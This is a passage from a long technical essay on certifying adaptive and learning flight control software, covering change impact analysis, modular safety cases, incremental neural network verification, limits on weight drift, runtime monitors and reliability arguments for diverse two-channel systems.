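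At such prices, small improvements are the first to be dropped. Suppose it cost £10 million to certify a flight computer, and a minor correction would save its operators £50,000 a year. If the correction meant repeating the whole assessment, nobody would make it on its own. The manufacturer would wait until it had enough changes to justify the expense, and a batch is harder to examine than one change. Repeating the assessment after every change is impossible for a controller that changes its weights 80 times a second, so engineers would have to cover all the changes with one argument beforehand or check each of them automatically.

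### When does old evidence still count?

To keep using evidence after a change, engineers first need to know which parts of the system it depended on. If the change affects none of those parts, the evidence remains valid. If it affects one, the evidence may still be valid, provided the changed part still meets every guarantee the other parts relied on, such as the accuracy and timing of its signals. A proof that no change of this kind can affect the property is best.

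Dependencies are easy to miss. *Enhancing the Maintainability of Safety Cases Using Safety Contracts* (Jaradat, 2015) gives the example of the 1988 Clapham Junction rail collision, which killed 35 people and injured nearly 500. British Rail staff had installed new signal wiring without properly terminating the old wires, and the signal failed. Testing only the new wiring could have missed the fault, because it came from old wires that should no longer have been in use. The signalling had no safety case (an explicit safety argument backed by evidence). Jaradat thinks a safety case explaining why the wire checks mattered might have helped, though it would also have had to reach the people doing the wiring.

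Change impact analysis is the search for everything a change might affect. British rules for naval ships and railways have required operators to update the safety case when the system changes, but according to Jaradat, the standards offer little advice on how to do it.

His own method is to calculate in advance how much change the evidence can absorb. It starts from a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of faults that could cause an accident. Suppose an accident happens if parts A and B both fail, or if part C fails alone. If the failures are independent and rare, its probability is roughly

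P = P_A × P_B + P_C

With P_A and P_B at 10⁻⁴ and P_C at 5 × 10⁻⁹, P is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. If the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁸, P_A could rise by half, or P_C could double, without anyone having to revisit the argument. An engineer who replaces A with a part that fails 20% more often can therefore keep the rest of the evidence. But A and C share the same margin, so if P_A rose by half and P_C also doubled, P would be 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, which exceeds the limit.

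### Gordon's adaptive plans

Diana Gordon, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, looked for changes that an agent could make to its own plans without a new check. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000) represents each plan as a finite-state machine, which has a fixed list of states and a rule for which actions lead from one state to another. Learning makes small edits to this machine. Before the agent enters service, a model checker confirms that the plan has the required properties. After each edit, the agent checks those properties again unless that kind of edit is known to preserve them.

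Gordon's running example has two planetary rovers and a lander. The first rover collects samples and hands them to the second, which takes them to the lander. Gordon considers two kinds of property. An invariance property holds if something never happens, for example if the second rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting to Earth. A response property holds if one event is always eventually followed by another. In this example, whenever the first rover delivers, the lander must eventually receive something.

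A smaller machine is enough to show how an edit can break one kind of property and not the other. Take a warehouse robot with this plan:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | look | Searching |
| Searching | grip | Carrying |
| Carrying | drive | Docked |
| Docked | release | Searching |

The robot must never sprint, and no row in the table allows it to. It must also release every parcel it grips, which it does because Carrying leads only to Docked. Suppose the dock is often busy and the robot learns to keep driving with its parcel, so that "drive" leads back to Carrying. This changes only one entry in the table. The robot still never sprints, because the change made no new action possible. But it can now grip a parcel and drive around forever without releasing it.

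Gordon proves which edits are safe by considering the set of all action sequences that a plan allows. Deleting a transition can only remove sequences from this set. If every sequence had some property before, every remaining sequence has it afterwards. Narrowing the conditions for a transition is safe for the same reason. If the lander's transmitter breaks, for example, the lander can delete "transmit" from its plan without checking anything. For a single plan, her main results are:

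| Edit | "Never" properties | "Eventually" properties |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a transition or narrow its conditions | Always preserved | Always preserved |
| Move a condition to another existing transition from the same state, or back to that state | Always preserved | Need checking |
| Add a transition or widen its conditions | Need checking | Need checking |

The first row depends on Gordon's assumption that the learner never leaves a state without a way forward. If the warehouse robot deleted "release", it could grip a parcel, drive to the dock and get stuck there. Gordon's definitions count only sequences that continue forever, so they would exclude this one, and the remaining sequences, in which the robot keeps looking forever, would satisfy the property. The learner also has to check that the edited plan still allows some behaviour, and Gordon was still developing an efficient way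 to do that.

The middle row holds only when there is one plan. If the rovers and lander each edit their own plan, an edit that looks harmless in one can let the group reach a new combination of states. Only deleting and narrowing are then safe without a check. Hartley found the same difficulty in layered robots, where changing one part could disrupt the others.

Gordon wrote faster checks for the remaining edits. The general one starts from the altered transition instead of from the beginning of the plan. In the warehouse example, it would start at Carrying, follow "drive" back to Carrying, and find the endless loop at once. More specialised checks cover only the edited transition. If the robot learns a new action that takes it from one state to another, and an existing action already does the same, the check for a "never" property only has to test whether the new action is forbidden.

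### How much faster were her checks?

Gordon timed the checks on randomly generated plans for three agents. In the larger tests each agent had 45 states, so together they had 45³ = 91,125 joint states. These are average times from 30 runs on a workstation of the period:

| Edit and property | Full check | Faster check | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one entry changed, "eventually" property | 0.77 s | 0.093 s | about 8 times |
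| Conditions widened, "never" property | 0.205 s | 0.000002 s | about 100,000 times |
| Conditions widened, "eventually" property | 2,871 s | 0.000006 s | about 480 million times |

Gordon describes the last figure as a half-billion-fold speed-up, from 48 minutes to a few millionths of a second, but the two checks did rather different jobs. The full check found every violation in the plan, over 12,000 per run on average, and probably spent most of its time finding them. The fast check inspected one transition and returned a yes or no. Half of its predictions for the larger plans were wrong, all of them false alarms. Gordon's general incremental check took 2,424 seconds on the same problems, and the difference from the full check was not statistically significant.

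She replies that an agent with such a fast check can tolerate false alarms, because it can try one edit after another until one passes. This works if there are plenty of useful edits. A damaged aircraft might have only one, and rejecting it by mistake could be fatal.

Her method also cannot express time limits or probabilities. It can check that "the aircraft eventually recovers", but not that "the aircraft recovers within two seconds". And a flight controller with continuously varying weights has no table of states to edit. Still, the proofs about deletion and narrowing apply to a plan of any size and add no computation at run time. If a designer can restrict learning to removing options from a verified plan, the required properties will still hold without being verified again.

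### Certifying parts separately

Many companies build an aircraft's software, and it has no single owner who could run a check like Gordon's on all of it. Rushby (2001), in *Modular Certification*, explains that regulators certify an aircraft as a whole and had no established basis for certifying a software component separately. A company that wanted to reuse a component on another aircraft had to argue again that it was safe.

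Shared computers complicated re-verification. In older airliners, each major function had its own computer. In integrated modular avionics, several functions run on common hardware, and an airline can in principle add or replace one without changing the others. Bate and Kelly, in *Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems*, object that a single safety case for one fixed configuration removes this benefit, because every new configuration needs a new case. If ten functions each have two approved versions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible configurations.

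Rushby's solution is assume-guarantee reasoning. Rushby's example is an engine controller that sends thrust data to a thrust reverser, which redirects the engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. Both may run on the same computer. An examiner certifies each one on stated assumptions about the other. For example, the reverser might be safe if the thrust data is accurate, and the controller might be safe if the reverser stays shut in flight.

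This argument is circular if stated carelessly, since each component is safe only if the other one is. Rushby avoids the circularity with a proof rule that takes time into account. Each component must meet its guarantee at the next moment if the other has met its own up to now. If both meet their guarantees at the start, neither can be the first to fail, so both continue to meet them. This is again mathematical induction, over moments of time instead of versions of the system.

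A component that fails no longer meets its normal guarantees, so Rushby separates these from weaker ones that hold after a failure. For example, the engine controller might be guaranteed to mark its thrust figure as invalid if it can no longer calculate thrust, and the reverser would then have to be safe without the figure. Otherwise the first failure could cause a series of others, which Rushby calls domino failures. As in Simplex, the computer must also keep the programs' memory and processor time separate, or their guarantees can't be relied on.

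Rushby's *Modular Certification Research Activities* lists a further problem, coupling through the plant. Two programs that exchange no data can still affect each other by moving the same aircraft. This matters a great deal for learning controllers. After a thousand weight updates, a controller's software interface can look unchanged, with commands in the same format, range and timing, but the aircraft may respond to a gust quite differently. An autothrottle tuned to the old response would then no longer match the aircraft's behaviour. The guarantees in a contract therefore have to cover physical behaviour, such as how fast the nose may pitch, which is harder to verify than a data format.

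### Did modular safety cases reduce the cost?

The Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium of BAE Systems, General Dynamics UK and three other companies, tried to make this practical with funding from the UK Ministry of Defence. It aimed to make the cost of re-certification depend on the size and complexity of the change rather than those of the system.

The group first listed the changes an aircraft was likely to need during its life, such as new customer requirements or replacements for discontinued computer parts. It narrowed the list to the likely and important changes, then set the module boundaries so that each one would affect as few modules as possible. Engineers recorded what each module guarantees and what it depends on.

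Suppose a fuel gauge module guarantees a reading within 2% of the true value, and a module that calculates the aircraft's remaining range needs a reading within 3%. If a new version of the gauge guarantees 2.5%, engineers must verify the gauge again, but the evidence for the range calculation remains valid. If the new version guarantees only 4%, they must also verify the range calculation again, and then anything that depends on it.

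The group also put a written contract between the modules' safety arguments. The argument for the range calculation refers to this contract instead of directly to a particular claim about the gauge, so when that claim changes, the group has to edit only the contract.

Fenn and colleagues tried the method on the mission computer of an aircraft that the ministry was buying. They wrote a modular safety case for its software alongside the conventional one, so the project would lose nothing if the experiment failed. They concluded that the approach was feasible but reported no measured savings. They couldn't have measured the most important saving, which comes when the system changes, because the trial covered only building the modular case and the procedure for handling changes was immature. In 2015, Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat found that the group's process still lacked detailed guidelines for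 handling the impact of a change.

The savings are likely to be uneven. The method needs more analysis at the start, and Fenn and colleagues accept that for a small system the later savings may never make up for this. The module boundaries suit predicted changes, so an unexpected change may cut across several modules and reopen most of the case anyway. The method also relies on having found all the dependencies, which the engineers in the trial did by hand. They thought this adequate for the level of assurance they needed, but wanted more formal methods for systems with higher risks.

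Regulators have adopted part of the idea. The FAA published guidance on reusable software components in 2004. *Integrated Modular Avionics*, a proposal from EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, sets out an incremental process that starts with the modules of the shared computer and ends with its installation on the aircraft. So a supplier can get credit for a component before anyone chooses an aircraft for it, but installing it still requires approval.

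### Reusing proofs about neural networks

A neural network has no obvious modules. Changing one weight can alter the output for nearly every input, so engineers cannot isolate the affected part and keep the earlier evidence for the rest. They can sometimes keep the structure of an earlier proof.

Suppose a verifier has to show that a network never commands more than 5 degrees of elevator at any speed from 0 to 100 metres per second. Its estimate for the whole range is too loose, so it splits the range at 50. The lower half passes, but the estimate for the upper half is still too loose, so the verifier splits that half at 75, and both quarters pass. The proof takes five calculations and ends with three cases that cover the range. After a small change to the weights, the verifier can start with those three cases and skip the two calculations that were too loose. It still calculates each case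 with the new weights, so poorly placed splits can slow verification but cannot lead to a false proof.

IVAN, which Shubham Ugare and colleagues published in 2023, works in this way. It verified altered versions of collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons about 3.8 times as fast as starting again, and altered image classifiers about 2.4 times as fast. An earlier tool from the same group, FANC, transfers the estimated bounds on neurons inside the network and was up to 4.1 times faster. In 2025, Guanqin Zhang and colleagues improved on IVAN by first examining the cases most likely to contain a violation. On 1,445 problems from 15 image-recognition networks, their tool found violations sooner but was no faster than IVAN when the altered network was safe, because a safe result requires every case to pass and the order then makes little difference.

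*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) covers the opposite case, where the network stays the same but the question changes. While working on one question, a verifier learns that some combinations of neuron states are impossible, and it can reuse these facts for a related question under certain conditions. For example, a combination that cannot occur at any speed from 0 to 100 also cannot occur from 0 to 50. But it might occur at 150, so facts learned in a small flight envelope do not automatically carry over to a larger one, and test programmes usually widen the envelope.

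These gains would help a manufacturer that updates a network twice a year. A check that takes an hour would take about 16 minutes at IVAN's best average speed-up. They do little for learning in flight, because the F-15's networks changed their weights every 12.5 milliseconds. A verifier that needed a minute would have to become 4,800 times faster to keep up. In 2021, Tianhao Wei and Changliu Liu reported speed-ups of up to 100 times in verifying networks that change during operation. Part of their method is to calculate how far the weights can move before the old proof no longer applies, and to verify again only when they move beyond that limit.

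### How far may the weights move?

For the F-15's networks, this calculation would have been easy, because each output was a weighted sum of the inputs. The pitch network had seven weights, so if no input exceeds 1 and no weight changes by more than 0.01, its output cannot change by more than 0.07.

Networks with S-shaped neurons need a little more work. Take the two-neuron network from the earlier error-bound example,

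f(x) = v₁·tanh(w₁x + b₁) + v₂·tanh(w₂x + b₂)

with v₁ = 2 and v₂ = −1, which agreed with a trusted table to within 0.035. Let x range from 0 to 10, and let an update change each of the six parameters by at most 0.001. Since tanh never exceeds 1 in size and its slope never exceeds 1, the changes in v₁ and v₂ add at most 0.002 to the output. The changes inside the brackets add at most

(2 + 1) × (0.001 × 10 + 0.001) = 0.033

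The output therefore shifts by at most 0.035, and the updated network agrees with the table to within 0.07. The network doesn't need another test on the grid, but changing each parameter by one-thousandth has doubled the error bound.

The bound gets worse quickly in deeper networks. If each of four later layers can triple a disturbance, a change in the first layer could be 3⁴ = 81 times larger at the output. The true effect is usually far smaller, but a certifier can rely only on what the engineers have proved. Such limits are therefore most useful for small networks, or for large ones in which only the last layer learns.

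### How small changes add up

Suppose that engineers allow a controller to update itself as long as no update shifts any command by more than 0.2 degrees. Simulations of the original controller showed that its commands could be off by up to 5 degrees before the aircraft became unsafe. Each update looks harmless next to that margin. But

25 × 0.2° = 5°

so 25 updates in the same direction can use up the whole margin, and the 26th can take the aircraft past it. Every one of them would have passed a comparison with the version before. At 80 updates a second, this would take about a third of a second.

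An engineer should plan for the straight sum of the shifts, because learning rules keep pushing in one direction while an error persists. In the earlier one-parameter example, the gain kept rising from sensor noise alone. If the shifts were equally likely to be up or down, they would mostly cancel. The typical total after n updates would then be 0.2° × √n, and reaching 5 degrees would take about 625 updates.

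Gordon's safe edits do not have this problem. Deleting a transition leaves a "never" property exactly as true as it was, so a thousand deletions do too. The trouble arises when each step is allowed to use up a little of a limited margin. The remedy is to compare each new version with the original baseline as well as with the last version:

|uₙ(x) − uₙ₋₁(x)| ≤ 0.2° and |uₙ(x) − u₀(x)| ≤ 5°

for every input x, where uₙ is the command after n updates. The comparison with the last version catches a sudden jump, and the one with the baseline catches slow drift.

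Other changes may also use up the margin. If the airline fits a slower actuator that takes 2 of the 5 degrees, only 3 remain for learning, enough for 15 updates in one direction. The engineers who approve the actuator and those who approve the learning rule may work for different companies, and each group could assume it can use the whole margin, as with parts A and C in the fault tree, so somebody has to keep a single record of how much has been used.

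Engineers can also certify a whole region of weights once and keep the learning inside it. *Provably Safe Model Updates*, a 2025 preprint, describes how to calculate a region in which every setting of the weights meets a given specification. If an update would take the weights outside the region, the software moves them to the nearest point inside it. The proof covers any number of updates because the region doesn't change. The caps on the F-15's weights also kept learning within a region, but without a proof that every combination of weights under the caps was safe. For a large network, the provable region may be so small that the controller can learn hardly anything.

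A controller that is learning something useful will eventually reach the limits of what the original evidence covers. Engineers can then make the new version the baseline, but only after verifying it as thoroughly as they verified the first. If they change the baseline after every routine check, they will again be comparing each version only with the previous one.

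## What kind of argument could persuade a certifier?

A certifier who receives stability proofs, flight-test results and limits on how far the weights may change still has to decide whether this evidence shows that the aircraft is safe. DO-178B requires the developer to produce the evidence but not to explain how it shows safety. In a safety case, the developer writes down that explanation so the certifier can check it for flaws.

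In *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra describe a safety case as claims about the system, evidence, and an argument linking the two. For NASA's F-15, one claim might be that no fault in the neural networks can change the vertical acceleration by more than 2 g, the limit the pilots had asked for. The evidence would be the simulated hardover that reached only about 2.3 g, which is 1.3 g above steady level flight. The argument would have to explain why a hardover is the worst thing the networks can do, and why engineers can trust the simulator. A developer following a list of required documents would hand over the simulation records but might never write down either explanation.

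Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, finds the same gap in one of DO-178B's best-known requirements. For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. He says it isn't clear whether passing is supposed to show that the testing was thorough, the requirements were good, or the program does nothing unintended.

### Why Rushby preferred a safety case

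Rushby accepts standards in fields that change slowly, because their writers can include the lessons of earlier systems and developers who follow them reach at least a minimum quality. But he objects that some technology changes faster than anyone can gather the experience a standard needs. Civil aviation, for example, had no experience of adaptive flight control.

He also thinks DO-178B stops the safety analysis too early. Engineers analyse hazards down to the software requirements, then show only that the program meets them. In a safety case, they would continue the hazard analysis into the design of the learning component and ask what harm the component could do.

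In *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software* (2007), Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues explain that the program that runs a neural network could meet DO-178B's strictest level and the certifier still wouldn't know whether the learned weights can fly the aircraft. They suggest defining adaptive systems as those for which a conventional safety argument could be misleading.

Rushby himself raises the main objection to safety cases: a large, complicated argument can look sound and still be wrong, and a certifier who gives up the standard loses the minimum it guarantees. Bishop and colleagues, who assess safety cases professionally, report that the link between evidence and claim is often tenuous in software safety cases.

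The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, shows how badly a safety case can fail. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case, drawn up between 2001 and 2005, had been the best opportunity to catch the design flaws behind the fire. But the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with such a long service record was safe, and they left about 40% of the hazards they listed unresolved.

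### Writing the argument as a theorem

Rushby's remedy in 2009 was to let a computer check as much of the argument as possible. He writes each checkable part in the form

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ C

If assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold and the engineers build the system to design S, then claim C follows. The computer checks that C follows, and human experts judge whether the assumptions are believable. Some advocates of safety cases prefer the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's looser scheme, in which a conclusion may hold "presumably" or "probably". Rushby replies that doubts about an aircraft are doubts about facts, so engineers can write them down as assumptions and investigate them.

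The checking tool is an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. To test a claim, an engineer uses it to search for a sequence of events in which every assumption is true and the claim is false. If the solver finds one, the argument is flawed, and the sequence shows the engineer where. If it finds none within, say, ten steps, the engineer has it try to prove by induction that none exists at any length.

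Rushby's example is a self-checking pair, loosely based on the fuel computers of the Airbus A340. Two computers receive the same sensor data and calculate the same command. A checker passes on the first computer's command and raises a fault flag if the two ever disagree. He wanted to prove that the command is correct whenever the flag has not been raised.

With a fault in only one computer, the solver proved that the checker always notices. It then found three ways for a wrong command to slip through:

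| What goes wrong | Why the checker misses it | Assumption needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both computers fail at once | They produce the same wrong command | When both are faulty, their outputs differ |
| The wiring delivers different data to each | A fault makes the outputs match anyway | When the inputs differ, the outputs differ |
| The wiring delivers the same wrong data to both | Both calculate correctly from bad data | When the inputs agree, they are right |

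The middle case is the least obvious. Suppose a reading of 10 calls for 5 degrees of elevator and a reading of 12 calls for 6. The true reading is 10, but one computer receives 12 and correctly outputs 6. The other receives 10 and, because of a fault, also outputs 6. The two outputs match, so the checker passes on the wrong command.

The solver proved the claim when given all three assumptions and found a counterexample when any one was removed. Each check whose running time Rushby reports took less than a tenth of a second. The exercise also drew attention to the distribution of sensor data, which can fail in more complicated ways than engineers often assume. For example, a weak voltage can fall between the levels for 0 and 1, and two computers on the same wire may read it differently.

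The proof covers any control law because Rushby assumes only that the same input always gives the same output. A learning controller breaks that assumption, since its output also depends on what it has learned. Rushby shows how to add a memory to the model but leaves it out of the analysis, and he planned to examine an adaptive system later. The solver also can't find a hazard that isn't in the model. For example, two computers on one power supply may fail together, and Rushby leaves that hazard to the rest of the safety case.

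In a 2015 paper, *Formal Assurance Arguments: A Solution in Search of a Problem?*, Patrick Graydon of NASA found little evidence that writing safety arguments in formal logic was worth the effort. Rushby's example is good evidence that a solver can find missing assumptions in a small, well-defined piece of an argument, but it doesn't show that the same would work for a whole aircraft, where much of the argument is about the weather, the crew and the quality of the tests.

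### Moving part of the check into flight

Once engineers have written their assumptions down, a monitoring program can check some of them during flight. Rushby called this "runtime certification", a name he admitted was meant to provoke. The certifier approves the argument and the monitor before the aircraft enters service, and the monitor supplies the last part of the evidence as the aircraft flies. Rushby still wanted conventional assurance done beforehand. He thought it had become so effective under expected conditions that attention could turn to unexpected ones, such as major structural damage.

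He proposed monitoring assumptions, unusual behaviour and safety properties, because each can miss problems that another would catch. An incident on a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, in August 2005 showed the limits of monitoring assumptions. The unit that measures the aircraft's motion had two faulty accelerometers, but its restart procedure assumed at most one. The autopilot then made a series of wild manoeuvres in response to almost random data. A monitor could not simply have checked the assumption, because a computer can't always tell that a sensor is faulty.

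A monitor can instead watch for behavior that the software never showed in testing, such as steps carried out in a new order. Such behavior may come from an error or just from an untested situation. If an untested situation is more likely, Rushby would have the monitor record the event and take no action.

An incident on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 shows why the choice of safety property matters. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that moved fuel between tanks calculated the correct commands, but a fault prevented it from sending them. There was a separate low-fuel warning, but another computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Checking each program against its own requirements would not have helped, because the requirements were at fault. A monitor comparing the amounts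 of fuel in different tanks could have raised the alarm much earlier.

A monitor must also be able to detect when the property is violated. It can never detect a violation of "the pumps will eventually run", because the pumps might still start however long they have been idle. Adding a deadline, as in "the pumps run at least once an hour", makes the property checkable. In Gordon's terms, the deadline turns an "eventually" property into a "never" property.

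For adaptive control, Rushby wanted monitoring to continue after the switch to the adaptive mode, to check that the adaptive controller stayed within essential safety limits. The weakness is that this monitoring detects problems in flight, when a certifier can no longer keep the aircraft on the ground. The system then needs something safe to switch to, which may not exist after severe damage.

### A monitor that might be perfect

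If everything depends on the monitor, the certifier will want to know how likely the monitor is to fail. Testing can't establish very small failure rates, and multiplying the failure rates of two programs usually underestimates the chance that both will fail. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a case in which multiplication is valid.

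The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults. It was required to have at most a one in 1,000 chance of failing when the reactor needed to shut down. The other system is hard-wired and so simple that it might contain no design faults.

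Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect", where perfect means that it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. A system with a reliability of 0.999 fails on average once in 1,000 demands. A 0.999 probability of perfection means that if engineers built 1,000 systems in the same way, we would expect one to have a fault and the other 999 never to fail.

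Suppose the main channel fails on 10⁻⁴ of demands and the monitor has a probability of 10⁻³ of being imperfect. If the monitor is perfect, the two can't fail together. If it isn't, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails every time the main channel does. So

P(both fail) ≤ P(main channel fails) × P(monitor imperfect) = 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

Multiplying the probabilities works because whether the monitor has a fault can't depend on which demand comes next. A difficult demand makes the main channel more likely to fail, but it can't introduce a fault into a perfect monitor.

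In practice nobody knows the two probabilities, and an assessor's doubts about them may be linked. Suppose the assessor thinks there is an even chance that the developers misunderstood the problem. If they did, the probabilities are 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻³, and if they didn't, both are zero. The averages are still 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, but the average chance of joint failure is now 2 × 10⁻⁷, twice the product of those averages.

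Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a separate allowance, C, for anything that could defeat both channels at once, such as a shared sensor or a mistaken safety requirement. They suggest 10⁻⁵, borrowing from British nuclear practice, which sets that limit on claims about common faults. The bound becomes

10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁷ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁵

The allowance for common faults now makes up 99% of the total, so the 10⁻⁷ hardly matters. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that people may need to distrust claims of extremely high reliability, or that a single allowance may be too crude a way to handle linked doubts. Littlewood and Povyakalo later offered an alternative that doesn't assume independence, in which the assessor multiplies the claims and adds the doubts. An assessor who is 95% sure of the 10⁻⁴ and 90% sure of the 10⁻³ can be at least 85% sure of the 10⁻⁷. This is much weaker than it first appears,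 because it leaves up to a 15% chance that the true figure is worse.

### Does the result apply to a learning controller?

A reactor can shut down, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so for aircraft Littlewood and Rushby calculate with failures per hour. The rate of undetected failures is at most

M + F × P

where M is the failure rate of anything the controller and monitor share, F is the controller's own failure rate, and P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect. With F at 10⁻⁵ per hour and P at 10⁻³, the product is 10⁻⁸, still ten times the limit for a catastrophic failure. Detection is also only half the job, because some other part of the aircraft then has to take over.

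The formula still requires a value for F, which nobody has for a learning controller. If the assessor assumes the worst, that the controller is certain to fail, a monitor with a 10⁻³ chance of being imperfect reduces the probability of an undetected failure only to 10⁻³. So even with a possibly perfect monitor, the assessor still needs to know something about how well the learning works.

False alarms need a separate calculation, because here the main channel can't compensate for the monitor. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that if responding to a false alarm is dangerous, the chance of the monitor being imperfect in this respect might have to be as low as 10⁻⁶. That chance could be higher if tests showed that false alarms are rare. Switching a healthy airliner to adaptive control is a dangerous response, and Rushby accepts that the monitor's perfection matters most in this arrangement.

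A monitor can also meet its specification perfectly and still check for the wrong thing. The monitor on American Airlines flight 903 worked exactly as specified, but the high roll rate it checked for was a poor sign of a faulty data bus. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a probability of perfection cannot account for this problem, because a warning sign works better on some occasions than on others.

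A figure such as 10⁻³ also has no obvious source. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible after formal verification, but concede that nobody has experience of assessing them. A later paper, *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system*, uses the record of similar earlier systems. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a method with no failures, it would take 998 flawless predecessors to bring the chance of imperfection down to one in 1,000. Few makers of flight software have built that many similar monitors, and a system that has never failed may still have a fault. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extended the reasoning to "quasi-perfect" channels, whose failure probability is so small that it is practically zero.

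### York's constrained neural networks

Another way to make the argument manageable is to restrict what the network can learn. Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly at the University of York began in 2003 by working out what a safety case for a neural network would have to show: that the network has learned the right function, behaves predictably and repeatably, tolerates faulty inputs, and doesn't produce hazardous outputs.

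They then designed the Safety Critical Artificial Neural Network, or SCANN, to make these claims easier to support. It combines a neural network with fuzzy rules. Each rule applies to some range of inputs, so an engineer can read the rule to see what the network will do in that range. In *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in ‘Intelligent’ Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd, Kelly and colleagues describe how SCANN would work in a jet engine, where separate controllers set the fuel flow, the nozzle area and the angle of the vanes that guide air into the compressor.

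The main hazard is surge, a violent disturbance of the airflow that can cut the thrust or destroy the engine. Before the engine enters service, engineers trace this hazard to particular errors by each controller, such as giving no output, giving one when it shouldn't, or jumping from one value to another. From these they derive limits on the network's function. For example, a limit might keep the fuel flow between 0.8 and 1.0 kilograms per second when the shaft turns at 80 to 90% of full speed (these numbers are invented). The network can learn any value within that range but none outside it.

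As in Simplex, the safety argument then depends on the limits rather than on what the network has learned. The certifier can examine the limits once, before the engine flies. For a controller with one or two inputs in known conditions, this is probably the most convincing argument anyone at York produced for learning in service.

The limits may be wrong for conditions the engineers didn't consider when they set them. In normal flight, an engine might have to keep a surge margin of 6.6% and a turbine blade temperature of 813°C. To avoid a collision, the pilot might need so much thrust that a margin of 1% and a temperature of 1,730°C would be acceptable. A network confined to the normal limits couldn't provide that thrust. Kurd and colleagues admit that engineers can't practically work out such limits for controllers with many inputs. Engineers also can't set the limits for each controller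 separately, because the fuel flow, nozzle and vanes all affect the same engine.

They therefore proposed letting the system change its own limits in flight. Software would rank the current dangers, search for new controller settings, and test each candidate on a model of the engine before using it. This would give the controller the freedom it needs in an emergency, but the safety argument would then depend on the model being accurate for an engine that has just been damaged. That is much the same problem the learning was meant to solve. The design was a conceptual framework, and they say much work remained.

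### The report for the US military

Alexander and colleagues, also at York, wrote their 2007 report for the US Air Force's European research office, with NASA as the intended reader. They had hoped to collect successful safety cases for adaptive flight control and extract the arguments that worked. Kelly and McDermid had developed this method in *Safety Case Patterns* after noticing that engineers in the same field keep reusing the same arguments. But Alexander's team found no safety cases for adaptive flight control, so they worked from first principles. They thought it "highly improbable" that all their proposals would last.

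An aircraft's behaviour can be normal, abnormal but safe, or unsafe. Developers use an adaptive controller to make some of the unsafe situations survivable. The developer therefore has to show that it behaves as safely as a conventional controller wherever the conventional one can cope, that it does better in some situations where the conventional one can't, and that the behaviour meant for a damaged aircraft can't cause trouble on a healthy one. Alternatively, the developer can argue that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, a British legal test that weighs the remaining risk against the cost of reducing it.

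NASA's original F-15 networks would have failed the first of these tests. With the left stabilator jammed at its normal position, Pilot B could fly in precise formation without the networks, but found roll control much worse with them on. Arguing that the networks' benefits for other failures outweighed this harm would have required much stronger evidence than the flights produced.

Alexander and colleagues also explained why it is difficult to limit an adaptive controller without making it useless. A damaged aircraft may need an unusual combination of control surface movements to fly straight, and a cap on how far each surface may move could prevent this. They therefore recommended limiting the motion of the whole aircraft, but said they lacked the expertise to judge how far this is possible. They expected learning in flight to cope with more kinds of damage than training beforehand, but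 called this a hypothesis.

Later researchers developed the patterns further. Hauge and Stølen, in *SACS*, combined patterns for requirements, designs and safety cases into a single method for adaptive control software. Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues (2011), in *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, tried York's general software patterns in two real projects. A pattern helps a developer include a step that others have found necessary, but the developer still has to supply the evidence for that step.

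### Safety cases for learning components today

The most widely used method now is AMLAS, which Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the same university published in 2021. It takes a developer through six stages, from defining what the learning component does in the larger system to putting it into operation, and each stage has its own argument pattern. Markus Borg and colleagues used AMLAS to write and publish a complete safety case for SMIRK, a research system that uses a neural network to detect pedestrians and brake a car. They tested SMIRK only in a simulator.

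AMLAS was designed for components that learn from labelled examples and then stop learning. In July 2025, Calum Imrie and colleagues proposed AMLAS-RL, a version for components that learn by trial and error, and illustrated it with a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without hitting anything. This task is closer to control than recognising pedestrians is, but it is still very different from flying an aircraft.

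Practice has gone furthest with road vehicles. The standard UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires the maker of an autonomous vehicle to write a safety case and lists the topics it must cover. This partly reconciles the two approaches, since the list sets a minimum and the developer still has to make the argument. In spring 2025 the American company Aurora finished its safety case for driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston and put them on the road. No regulator had to approve the case first, so Aurora itself decided that it was good enough. Within weeks Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request, though it said that safety didn't require this.

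The nearest thing to Rushby's runtime certification is the dynamic assurance case, which Erfan Asaadi, Ewen Denney and colleagues described in 2020. They applied it to an aircraft that uses a neural network and a camera to follow the centreline while taxiing. During operation, software keeps recalculating how much confidence the evidence justifies. If that confidence falls too low, the aircraft can slow down or stop, although stopping would not be a good response in flight.

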